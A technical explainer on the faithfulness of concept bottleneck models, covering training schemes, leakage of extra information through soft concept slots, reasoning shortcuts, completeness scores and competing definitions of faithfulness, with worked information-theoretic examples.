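# Faithfulness of concept bottleneck models: agreement with concept labels and sufficiency for the answer

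## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what is it meant to guarantee?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that makes a prediction in two steps. It first estimates a list of properties, called concepts, that people have chosen and named in advance, and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. For example, a bird classifier of this kind takes a photograph, estimates whether the wings are black, whether the bill is hooked and so on down a fixed list, and then picks a species. An ordinary neural network computes the species from the pixels through layers of unnamed numbers, so anyone who wants to know why it picked "crow" has to reconstruct a reason afterwards. A concept bottleneck model shows a reason from the start, such as that the bird has black wings, a black bill and a medium size.

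That reason is a faithful explanation only if each estimate represents the concept it is named after and the answer depends only on these estimates.

In 2009, before the approach had its current name, Kumar and colleagues used human-named attributes to recognise faces, and Lampert and colleagues used them to identify animals. Neural networks that predicted the answer directly from the input soon became more accurate than such systems. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach with modern networks, and most later work builds on its setup. Here x is the input (the photograph), y is the correct answer (the species), and c = (c₁, …, cₖ) is the list of concept labels, which human annotators set to 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The encoder g maps the input to k concept slots, ĉ = g(x), where a slot is the number or vector in the bottleneck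 assigned to one named concept. The head f maps the slots to a predicted answer, ŷ = f(ĉ). The model needs the annotators' labels only during training, and afterwards it needs only the photograph.

A developer can turn almost any neural network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to k units, one per concept, and adding a penalty when those units disagree with the concept labels. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, the encoder is a large pretrained image network and the head is a single linear layer, so each species' score is a weighted sum of the 112 concept units.

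### Three promises

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a hundred papers, lists three advantages of concept bottleneck models over an opaque network. The first is a readable explanation, because a user can see what led to the answer by looking at the slots and, if the head is simple enough, at the head's weights.

The second is correction. An intervention replaces a slot's value with the one that stands for the correct concept label, then recomputes the answer without retraining. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a black bird with a black beak. Changing only its size from "medium" to "large" may change the answer from crow to raven. Interventions can also be used to ask what-if questions. An intervention changes only a value inside the model, so it can improve the answer even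 when the concept doesn't cause the outcome being predicted. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may predict arthritis well without causing it.

Third, the split should help locate errors. If the model gets both the species and the "hooked bill" slot wrong, the encoder is the likely source of the error. If the species is wrong but every slot is right, the error is in the head.

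The wiring by itself secures rather little of this. It ensures that the photograph can influence the answer only through the slots. It does not ensure that the number in the "black wings" slot is about wings; training has to bring that about, and all three promises lean on it. Suppose the slot also held a trace of the background scenery. The head's weight on "black wings" would then misdescribe the reason for the answer, and a user who corrected the wing colour would wipe out the scenery along with it. A species error might come from that trace even though every slot, rounded to yes or no, matched its label. (The design also assumes that the concepts together determine the answer about as well as the photograph does.)

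### Training the encoder and the head

Two penalties drive the training. The concept loss measures how far the slots are from the labels. For yes-or-no concepts, with pⱼ the probability that slot j gives to its concept being present, it is usually the cross-entropy

concept loss = −Σⱼ [cⱼ log pⱼ + (1 − cⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ)].

A slot that assigns probability 0.9 to black wings on a black-winged bird adds about 0.11 to the concept loss (using natural logarithms), while one that assigns 0.1 adds about 2.3. The answer loss for species is likewise −log q, where q is the probability the head assigns to the correct species. When the answer is a number, squared error replaces both logarithmic losses.

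Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two:

- **Independent training.** The encoder minimises the concept loss. The head, separately, minimises the answer loss with the true labels c as its input. The two parts meet only at test time, when the head receives the encoder's estimates in place of the labels.
- **Sequential training.** The encoder trains first, in the same way. Developers then freeze it and train the head on its estimates, so the head can adapt to the encoder's habitual mistakes.
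- **Joint training.** Both parts train together on a weighted sum, answer loss + λ × concept loss.

Under joint training, the answer loss also trains the encoder, so a slot's value can shift because the shift helps predict the species. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes disagreement with the concept labels. At λ = 0 the labels have no effect, and the model is an ordinary network with a narrow layer. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the best answers while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for their medical task and 0.01 for birds. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the same values but warns that its results depend heavily on the choice.

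### What a slot can hold

A hard slot holds 0 or 1. A soft slot holds either a probability or a logit, the raw score that a sigmoid function turns into a probability (a logit of 0 corresponds to 0.5, a logit of 2.2 to about 0.9). An intervention on a hard slot or a probability overwrites it with 0 or 1. Logits are unbounded, so Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 95th percentile of that slot's training values if the concept was present and to the 5th if it was absent, a choice they called ad hoc. In the literature, the name for the slot type often also indicates how the model was trained. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025), a "hard" model has binary slots and is trained independently, while "soft" and "logit" models are trained jointly.

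An embedding slot holds a whole vector. The best-known design is the concept embedding model of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, which works as follows. A network turns the photograph into an intermediate code. From that code, two small layers per concept compute two vectors, v⁺ for the concept being present and v⁻ for its being absent. A scoring function, which all concepts share, reads both vectors and outputs the probability p that the concept is present. The slot is then the mixture

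v = p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻,

and the head receives all k mixtures side by side. With v⁺ = (2, 0), v⁻ = (0, 1) and p = 0.1, the slot holds (0.2, 0.9). A user who knows that the concept is in fact present sets p to 1, and the slot becomes (2, 0). Training is joint, with one addition, which the developers call RandInt: at random, in a quarter of cases in their experiments, the true label replaces p, so that the head gets used to interventions.

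The model computes the vectors v⁺ and v⁻ afresh from each photograph instead of using fixed codes for "yes" and "no", so two black-winged birds get two different versions of "black wings", both before and after an intervention. This flexibility is the source of the model's accuracy. On a face-recognition task with only six concepts, concept embedding models beat even an ordinary network of the same capacity by about 5 percentage points. The flexibility also lets the vectors carry a good deal of information besides wing colour. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted the vectors for "has white wings", birds with and without the concept formed two clear clusters, and birds of the same species lay close together within each cluster. They took this as a sign of rich semantics.

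Some models keep each slot as a single number and add units that have no concept name. These units form a side channel, a path from input to answer that bypasses the named concepts.

### What Koh and colleagues first showed

The 2020 experiments used two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was to identify 200 bird species in the CUB photographs. The table gives root-mean-square errors for the knee task and percentages of wrong predictions for the bird task. An ordinary network has no slots, so its concept errors come from a linear probe, a simple predictor fitted afterwards to its internal activations.

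| Training | Species error | Bird concept error | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Species error, new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 | 49.6% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 | 48.2% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 | 62.7% |

On X-rays the bottleneck did not reduce performance, but on birds it lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points. The drop was smallest under joint training, in which training on the answer also changes the slots. The small concept errors on birds are weak evidence that the slots are accurate, because only about one label in ten is positive, and a slot that always answered "absent" would be wrong just 10% of the time. The F1 score, which ignores correct "absent" answers, is more informative. It was 0.92 for the bottleneck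 and 0.77 for the probe.

For the last column, Koh and colleagues pasted the birds of each species onto their own kind of background in training, then reshuffled the pairing of species and backgrounds for the test. All models did worse, and the ordinary network's performance fell the most. A concept such as black wings appears in many species and therefore on many backgrounds, so it is less strongly associated with any one background.

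The intervention results attracted the most attention. Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, the gain required correcting several groups of concepts. In both tasks, the corrections came from a simulated expert that used the recorded labels. A joint X-ray model with λ at 0.01, tested as a control, got slightly worse when it received the correct concepts.

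Koh and colleagues took low concept error as a sign that the model's predicted concepts were aligned with the true concepts. They acknowledged in a footnote that a model could score well on a skewed test set by relying on spurious correlations.

### The datasets and the growth of the family

A handful of datasets recur in this literature, and they differ in where their concept labels come from.

- **CUB**, from Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)*, has 11,788 photographs with 312 yes-or-no attributes each. Koh and colleagues found the crowdworkers' labels noisy, replaced them with a majority vote per species and kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. In this version every crow has the label "black wings", including one whose wings are out of view.
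- **AwA2** (Animals with Attributes 2), which ISTA (2017) hosts, has 37,322 images of 50 animal classes, with 85 attribute values for each class and none for the single image.
- **CelebA**, according to MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* page, has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, with 40 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph.
- **CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100**, by Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, each have 60,000 thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes. They have no concept labels, so these have to come from elsewhere.
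- **dSprites**, by Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), has 737,280 computer-drawn shapes, one for every combination of shape, size, rotation and position (colour is a sixth factor, but always white).
- **Shapes3D**, from Burgess and Kim (2018), in *3D Shapes Dataset*, does the same with 480,000 simple three-dimensional scenes and six factors. In both generated sets the true concepts are known exactly and are independent of one another.

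The papers that Knab and colleagues surveyed include two from 2020, eleven from 2023 and fifty from 2025. More than 80% work only on images, though others cover text, video, time series and tables, and a few generate images or proteins. Graded slots and linear heads are the most common choices throughout. The largest change is in where the labels come from. Early models needed people to annotate every concept. Many recent ones have a language model propose the list of concepts, then use a vision-language model such as CLIP, which places pictures and phrases in a common space, to score how well each phrase fits each picture. This saves a great deal of annotation work, but a slot that matches such a label agrees with another model's judgement rather than a person's.

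Researchers are still proposing new variants. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extracts a structured set of concepts from a pretrained model without training any new parts, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* appeared in November 2026. Evaluation has developed more slowly. Knab and colleagues found that papers mostly report answer accuracy, concept accuracy or the effect of interventions, and rarely examine how the three relate.

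### Entropy and mutual information

The information a slot carries is usually measured in bits. Entropy measures uncertainty and is defined as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits.

The mutual information I(A; B) is how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A. Suppose a friend flips a fair coin out of sight and reports the result. If the friend is always right, the report provides 1 bit of information about the flip. If the friend is wrong at random one time in ten, it provides 0.53 bits, so a report with 90% accuracy provides only about half of the information. A report about an unrelated coin provides 0 bits.

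Conditional mutual information, I(A; B | D), is the information B adds about A for someone who already knows D. It can be smaller than plain mutual information, since the friend's report adds nothing for a person who watched the flip. It can also be larger. Suppose you flip two fair coins and ask whether they match. The first coin alone gives 0 bits about the answer, because a match is equally likely whether it lands heads or tails, but it gives 1 bit to someone who has seen the second coin. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built one of their test datasets on this pattern, with an answer that depends on whether two concepts differ. Anyone who checked such slots one at a time would conclude that neither was related to the answer.

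*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses I(Y; X | C) for the information that the photograph X still gives about the species Y once the concept labels C are known. The capital letters stand for quantities that vary across the data. If two equally common species share every concept label but can be told apart from the photograph, I(Y; X | C) is 1 bit for those birds.

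## What is the difference between matching labels and being sufficient for the answer?

Matching labels means that each slot agrees with the concept it stands for. Sufficiency means that the slots together contain enough information to determine the answer, regardless of their names. Shuffling the slot names in a trained bird classifier would leave its choice of species unchanged but turn its displayed reasons into nonsense. Conversely, every slot can match its label while the answer depends on something that no label records.

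We need five properties to describe both failures exactly. As before, X is the photograph, Y is the correct answer and C = (C₁, …, Cₖ) are the concept labels. Zⱼ is the value in slot j, and Z is the values in all the slots.

- **Label agreement.** The slot, rounded to 0 or 1, equals the label Cⱼ. The usual measure is accuracy. An alternative is the AUC, the probability that a random photograph with the concept gets a higher slot value than a random photograph without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.
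- **Sufficient for its concept:** I(Cⱼ; X | Zⱼ) = 0. Someone who has seen the slot can learn nothing more about the concept from the photograph.
- **Minimality:** I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0. Someone who knows the label can learn nothing more about the photograph from the slot.
- **Completeness:** I(Y; X | C) = 0. Someone who knows all the concept labels can learn nothing more about the answer from the photograph.
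- **Sufficiency for the answer:** I(Y; X | Z) = 0. Someone who has seen all the slots can learn nothing more about the answer from the photograph.

The idea of a minimal sufficient quantity comes from statistics and goes back to Ronald Fisher. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) applied it to single slots. An ordinary encoder always gives the same value for the same photograph, so its slot is minimal only if it takes one fixed value on every photograph labelled "black wings" and one fixed value on all the others. A slot that gives 0.97 for one black-winged bird and 0.91 for another is not minimal.

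### What training rewards

The concept loss pushes a slot towards both label agreement and sufficiency for its concept. Averaged over the data and measured in bits, it equals the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the slot, H(Cⱼ | Zⱼ), plus a further amount, never negative, for reading the slot badly. It follows that

I(Zⱼ; Cⱼ) ≥ H(Cⱼ) − concept loss.

If half of the birds have black wings, the label has an entropy of 1 bit, and a slot with an average loss of 0.2 bits must carry at least 0.8 bits about it. The same argument applies to the answer loss, which sets a floor under I(Z; Y). Because the encoder computes the slots from the photograph alone, the information about the answer splits into two parts:

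I(X; Y) = I(Z; Y) + I(X; Y | Z).

Maximizing I(Z; Y) therefore brings the last term to zero, which means Z is sufficient for the answer. Only joint training pushes the encoder toward sufficiency, because it also trains the encoder on the answer loss.

Neither loss rises when a slot carries extra information. Almudévar and colleagues note that a slot could encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the concept loss, as long as the concept can be read from it. They had to add a third penalty to get minimality.

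Completeness, by contrast, does not depend on the slots, because its formula contains only the photograph, the labels and the answer. Training therefore cannot change it, and a developer who wants a more complete model has to add concepts to the list or redefine existing ones. In the literature, completeness is also called the conditional-independence assumption, which states that the answer is independent of the photograph given the concept labels, or p(y | c) = p(y | c, x). Espinosa Zarlenga regards incompleteness as normal in real datasets, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a later task will need. For example, a classifier that has to recognise reptiles will struggle if "scales" is missing from its list.

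*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) cites a 2022 result that leakage occurs where this assumption fails. That explains the extra information that helps with the answer, but some of the extra information doesn't help. In experiments by Almudévar and colleagues, concept bottleneck models trained to identify the shape of an object in a computer-drawn scene also retained some information about the scene's orientation, which was irrelevant to the shape.

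If every slot is minimal, the slots depend on the photograph only through the labels, so together they contain no more information about the answer than the labels do. When the concept list is incomplete, the labels contain less information about the answer than the photograph does, so minimal slots cannot be sufficient for the answer, however well the model is trained. A developer with an incomplete list has to give up either minimality or sufficiency, and joint training usually produces slots that are not minimal.

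### A slot that matches its label and leaks

A slot can pass every check against its label and still carry other information, as a small example shows. Let c be a concept and n a second factor that nobody labels, such as whether the bird is standing on water. c and n are independent fair coin flips, and the answer is the pair (c, n), which has four equally likely values. The model has one slot, for c, and the table below gives its values. In the last two columns, a user intervenes with the correct label, which sets the slot to 0.95 if the concept is present and to 0.05 if it is absent.

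| c | n | Slot | Slot rounded | Slot after intervention | Answer after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | (1, 1), right |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 | (1, 1), wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | (0, 1), wrong |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | (0, 1), right |

The rounded slot always equals c, so label agreement is 100%, and the AUC is also perfect. But the four slot values are all different, so a head can distinguish them and get every answer right. A linear head is enough. If z is the slot value, the head can give the answer (0, 1) a score of 0, (0, 0) a score of z − 0.075, (1, 0) a score of 2z − 0.575 and (1, 1) a score of 3z − 1.5, and the right answer always has the highest score.

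The answer has 2 bits of entropy, of which the label provides 1 and the slot provides both. Completeness therefore fails by 1 bit, I(Y; X | C) = 1, and so does minimality, I(Z; X | C) = 1. The slot is sufficient for both its concept and the answer.

Rounding the slot to 0 or 1 before the head reads it removes n. Even the best possible head then has no information about n, so accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. The intervention causes the same drop, although the user has supplied a correct label for a concept that the model had already predicted correctly. Setting the slot to 0.95 makes the head compute its answer as if n were 1, which is true half of the time. A user who looked only at the displayed concept could not explain why confirming it changed the answer.

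Training would readily produce such a slot. Its average concept loss, in natural logarithms, is 0.0783. A slot that gave 0.925 whenever the concept was present and 0.075 whenever it was absent would contain no information about n and have a loss of 0.0780, so encoding n adds only about 0.0003 to the concept loss. It reduces the answer loss by far more, because a head that has to guess n has an answer loss of at least 0.69, while a head that can read n from the slot can bring its loss close to zero. Increasing λ, the weight on the concept loss, does not reliably solve the problem. The encoder can move the values to 0.999 and 0.998, which makes the added concept loss even smaller, and the head can increase its weights to distinguish the closer values.

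*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) uses a more extreme toy dataset, in which knowing the concept label does not help predict the answer. Any accuracy above chance on this dataset must come from information outside the label. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) likewise warns that high concept accuracy does not ensure that a slot has the meaning people expect.

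### Right answers from slots with the wrong names

The reverse failure needs two concepts. Let c₁ and c₂ be independent fair coin flips, and let the answer be c₁ XOR c₂, which is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The concept list is complete because the labels determine the answer. Suppose the encoder puts c₂ in slot 1 and c₁ in slot 2. The head computes the XOR of the two slots. XOR doesn't depend on order, so the answer is always right.

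Label agreement is at chance (50%) for both slots. Slot 1 holds 0 bits about c₁, the concept it is supposed to represent, and 1 bit about c₂. So neither slot is sufficient for its concept and neither is minimal, but together they are sufficient for the answer. If a user corrects slot 1 to the true value of c₁, both slots hold c₁, the head always answers 0, and accuracy falls to 50%. Correcting slot 2 as well restores accuracy to 100%, so a test that corrected every concept at once would not reveal the problem.

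Mutual information fails to detect the error in a variant of this example. Put each concept in its own slot but negate both, so that slot 1 holds 1 − c₁ and slot 2 holds 1 − c₂. The two negations cancel in an XOR, so the answer is again always right. Negating a bit doesn't change how much information it carries, so slot 1 still holds the full 1 bit about c₁ and nothing else. By the formulas, it is therefore sufficient for its concept and minimal. Label agreement does reveal the error, because it is 0%. For the user, the negated slots are worse than the swapped ones, because correcting just one of them makes every answer wrong.

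Negated slots occur in trained networks. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell whether two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, differed. The head was a fixed XOR rule, and the network received no labels for the digits. The network learned the task in all 20 training runs, but in 11 of them it classified every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, a set of wrong concepts that still gives the right answers.

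The number of shortcuts depends on the task and the encoder. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) counts them for an XOR of three bits. If the encoder sees all three bits at once, 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 ways of assigning concept values give the right answer every time, and only one is intended. The same formula gives 16 for two bits. If the encoder instead reads each of the three bits separately by the same rule, only the intended assignment always gives the right answer, because negating all three bits flips the answer and the answer loss penalizes the error.

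Concept labels remove most of this danger. Swapped or negated slots have a very high concept loss, so training with accurate labels and a reasonable λ will not produce them. These slots are a concern when labels are missing or unreliable, or when λ is close to zero. The leaking slot in the earlier example is harder to avoid because its labels were all correct.

### The completeness score

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known measure in this area, before concept bottleneck models took their modern form. It was designed to test whether a set of concepts is enough to explain an existing network that has no bottleneck. The paper splits the network f into a lower part, which turns the input into internal activations, and an upper part h, which turns the activations into an answer. Each concept is a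 direction in the space of activations. An input's concept scores v(x) measure how far its activations point in each of those directions, with low values set to zero.

Their reasoning rests on the notion of a sufficient statistic, a summary of the data that loses nothing relevant to a given question. If the concept scores are a sufficient statistic for the network's output, then some function g must be able to turn them back into activations from which h gives the same output as before. The accuracy of the best such g, which serves as a decoder, therefore indicates how much the concepts leave out. The completeness score is

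η = (max over g of P[h(g(v(x))) gives the correct answer] − a) / (P[f(x) gives the correct answer] − a),

where a is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose that a network is right 90% of the time on ten equally common classes, and that the best decoder gets 70% from the concept scores. Then η = (70 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.75.

Yeh and colleagues illustrate the score with an XOR of m fair bits. The score η is 1 when all m bits are concepts. Removing any one bit lowers it to 0, just as one coin alone gave no information about whether two coins matched.

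In practice nobody can search over every function g. Yeh and colleagues used a small neural network with 500 hidden units, and a different choice can give a different score. They also passed its output through the original network's h instead of training a new predictor, partly to save computation and partly to make the score reflect the network under study. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a version for a dataset with no network, in which g alone has to predict the correct answer. The choice of g matters a good deal in that version. For example, on the XOR of two bits, the best linear rule gets three of the four combinations right, so a linear g gives η = (75 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.5 even though the two concepts determine the answer completely. A low score may therefore mean either that the concepts are inadequate or that g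 is.

The name can also mislead because Yeh and colleagues compute the score from activations, so in the terms defined above it measures sufficiency for the answer, not completeness of the labels. For the leaking slot, η is 1 when computed from the soft slot but (50 − 25)/(100 − 25), or one third, when computed from the label c. The swapped and negated slots also score 1 when η is computed from the slot.

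Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, published in September, remove the dependence on one decoder from the definition. Their model completeness error is the smallest average gap between the network's outputs and anything that a predictor of any form could compute from the concepts. (The averages are root mean squares.) Nobody can calculate this directly, but they show that two measurable quantities limit it from above:

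completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

The reconstruction error is the average distance between the original activations and those a decoder rebuilds from the concepts. The fidelity error is how much the network's outputs change when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. L is the most the output can change per unit change in the activations. The right-hand inequality holds because the upper part of the network cannot magnify an error by more than a factor of L. The left-hand inequality holds because the decoder followed by the original upper part is one of the permitted predictors, so the best predictor does at least as well. If L is 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.1, the concepts can reproduce the outputs to within 0.2 on average.

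Kůr and colleagues tested the bounds on a standard image network, using five methods of finding concepts with 5, 25 or 50 concepts each. The bounds always held but were loose. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its bound when they placed the concepts just before the final layer, and about a tenth when they placed them one stage earlier. New predictors trained on the concepts reduced the error by at most about 9%, so the original decoder was already close to the best they could find.

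A good result on either measure is weak evidence about a concept bottleneck model. The head reads only the slots, so the slots reproduce the model's own answers perfectly by construction. The measures become informative when a model has a side channel, or when someone applies them to the labels. They also don't test whether each slot's content matches its name. Swapped slots allow a perfect reconstruction, as would slots filled with an invertible scrambling of the photograph. Kůr and colleagues state that the meaning of the concepts must be evaluated separately.

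### Rival definitions of faithfulness

Researchers define faithfulness for these models using different combinations of the five properties. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) call the slots faithful if they have the lowest achievable concept error on the task's own data. The choice of data matters because, in the models they study, developers add slots to a finished network and often train them on other images. With the usual losses, a slot that is faithful in this sense outputs the probability that its concept is present, given the photograph.

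Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, begin from a common general definition, "how accurately an explanation reflects the true reasoning process of the model". For a concept bottleneck model they turn this into two requirements, accurate detection of the concepts and absence of leakage. They measure leakage with two formulas, which they take from Parisini and colleagues:

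task leakage of slot i = max(0, [I(Zᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

interconcept leakage of slots i and j = max(0, [I(Zᵢ; Zⱼ) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)] / √(H(Zᵢ) H(Zⱼ))).

Almudévar and colleagues require each slot to hold all the information about its concept (sufficiency for the concept) and no other information (minimality). In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) work with models that may have no concept labels. They say a model has the "intended semantics" if its slots equal the true concepts up to reordering and reversible recoding, such as negation, and its head undoes those changes before applying the right rule.

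| Definition | Leaking slot | Swapped slots | Negated slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest concept error (Schmalwasser and colleagues) | passes on yes-or-no error | fail | fail |
| Accurate detection, no leakage (Moreau and colleagues) | fails | fail | fail |
| All and only its concept (Almudévar and colleagues) | fails | fail | pass |
| Correct up to order and coding (Bortolotti and colleagues) | outside its assumptions | pass | pass |

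The leaking slot makes no yes-or-no errors, so it passes the test of Schmalwasser and colleagues when the test counts those errors. Under cross-entropy it falls slightly short because the ideal values are 1 and 0, but a slot without n would fall short by almost as much. Their definition covers only the slots, not how the head uses them. They acknowledge this and report that a model can have faithful slots and still leak, or have unfaithful slots and no leakage.

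Moreau and colleagues' formula gives the leaking slot a task leakage of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, which is a clear failure. On the swapped slots, both of their leakage measures are 0, because neither slot alone carries information about the answer and the two slots are independent, just as the labels are. Only the detection requirement catches the swap. Espinosa Zarlenga defines interconcept leakage differently, by comparing a slot with the label of another concept, I(Zᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). On the swapped slots this gives 1 bit against 0, so this definition finds leakage where Moreau and colleagues' measure of the same name finds none.

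Moreau and colleagues' definition is the only one in the table that rejects all three models, but it can still miss leakage. Task leakage depends on the task, so if the answer in the first example were c alone, the same slot with the same four values would have a task leakage of 0, even though it would still carry n, which a later head might be able to use. The formula also examines only one slot at a time. Suppose one slot carries c₁ and n₁, another carries c₂ and n₂, all four are independent fair coin flips, and the answer is n₁ XOR n₂. Label agreement is perfect and both leakage measures are 0, yet all accuracy above chance comes from leaked information. Checking minimality reveals this leakage, because minimality fails by 1 bit in each slot.

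The negated slots satisfy the definition of Almudévar and colleagues because it consists entirely of mutual information, which negation doesn't change. The models they train are less prone to negation because an extra penalty fixes the sign by pulling a slot towards +3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. Bortolotti and colleagues deliberately allow swaps and negations. Without labels, the slots start with no names, and a user has to match them to concepts afterwards, which would reveal a swap or a negation. In a model that already displays a name above each slot, allowing them would mean accepting plainly false explanations. Bortolotti and colleagues also assume that the true concepts determine the answer, but the leaking slot's single concept does not.

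The definitions of Schmalwasser and Almudévar conflict most sharply when a photograph leaves a concept uncertain. Suppose the wings are hidden in half of the photographs, and half of the birds have black wings whether or not the wings are visible. The slot with the lowest concept loss gives 1 or 0 when the wings are visible and 0.5 when they are hidden. Schmalwasser and colleagues would call this slot faithful. But among the photographs labelled "black wings", its value is 1 or 0.5 depending on whether the wings are visible. It therefore carries 1 bit of information about their visibility, so it is not minimal under Almudévar's definition.

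Exact minimality would leave this slot with no information about wing colour. Almudévar and colleagues show that it is equivalent to p(zⱼ | cⱼ) = p(zⱼ | x), meaning that the slot must behave in the same way on every photograph with a given label. A photograph with hidden wings can have either label, so the slot would have to behave on it both as it does for black wings and as it does for other wings. This is possible only if the slot behaves identically for both labels. Almudévar and colleagues' training method penalises departures from minimality with an adjustable weight, so a developer who uses it has to decide how far to push a 0.5 that reflects real uncertainty towards a yes or a no.

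## How can a concept prediction be accurate without measuring what it names?

A slot that matches its label can fail to measure its concept in two ways. It can carry extra information, as the leaking slot did when its values also encoded whether the bird was standing on water. Or its value can come from the wrong evidence, as it would if the encoder computed a "black wings" slot from the colour of the breast.

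The information formulas can detect extra content, but they cannot detect that the encoder used the wrong evidence. Suppose that in some dataset the birds with black wings are exactly the birds with black breasts. A slot that gives 1 for a black breast and 0 otherwise then matches the "black wings" label on every photograph. Its label agreement is 100%, and it is sufficient for its concept and minimal, although the encoder never uses the pixels that show the wings. Mutual information depends on which values occur together, not on how the encoder arrived at them. To find wrong evidence, a researcher has to trace what the encoder uses, or change the photograph and check whether the slot's value changes.

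### Odd and even from two concepts that never occur

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known demonstration of extra content in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model had to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it had only two concept slots, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, keeping equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both labels were then "no" for every image, so they carried no information, and a head given only the labels would be right half of the time.

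Training was sequential, so the encoder got no signal from the parity task. The head received only the encoder's two probabilities and predicted parity correctly 69% of the time.

Joint training could not explain this. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* had attributed the extra content to joint training because it found that sequentially trained models with a single slot did only about as well as the true label allowed. In the parity experiment, training did not reward the encoder for storing parity, yet the head could still recover it.

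*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* reran the experiment, which it describes with 3s and 4s as the missing digits, and replaced the head with a lookup. For each test image, the lookup finds the three training images with the closest slot values and takes a majority vote on their parity. Over ten runs, it was right 67.3% of the time with soft slots and 50.5% with rounded ones. The useful information was therefore entirely in the differences that rounding removes.

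Mahinpei and colleagues also traced what those differences encoded. They computed the first principal component of the images, the direction in pixel space along which the images vary most. An image's position along that direction alone predicted parity with 86% accuracy. That position had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is a 4" slot and −0.67 with the "is a 5" slot, so each slot roughly measured a digit's overall look.

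### How soft values preserve the geometry of the input

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* explains the effect with points on a plane. The points form four clusters, and a simple encoder has to learn one yes-or-no concept, true of the upper two clusters and false of the lower two. By design, the concept label does not help predict the answer.

The encoder first computes a weighted sum of a point's coordinates. Geometrically, this projects the point onto a line, so the sum records how far along the line the point lies and discards its position across it. The sigmoid then changes the spacing of the points but never their order. If the encoder's weights are (0, 1), for example, the logit is simply the point's height, and the cluster centres get these values:

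| Cluster centre | Concept | Answer | Logit | Soft slot | Rounded slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 0 |

A head that can set three thresholds on the soft slot answers correctly for every centre. The rounded slot records only which side of the dividing line a point is on, and each side contains both answers. When the encoders were trained and the points were scattered around the centres, accuracy was 85.6% with soft slots and 49.5% with rounded ones.

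The same thing happens when every label is "no", as in the parity experiment. The encoder learns a dividing line beyond all the data, so every slot value is close to 0, but the points are still at different distances from the line. Logits of −7 and −9 become probabilities of about 0.0009 and 0.0001, which look identical on a display but are easy for a head to tell apart. On a toy dataset of this kind, accuracy was 98.1% with soft slots and 47.4% with rounded ones.

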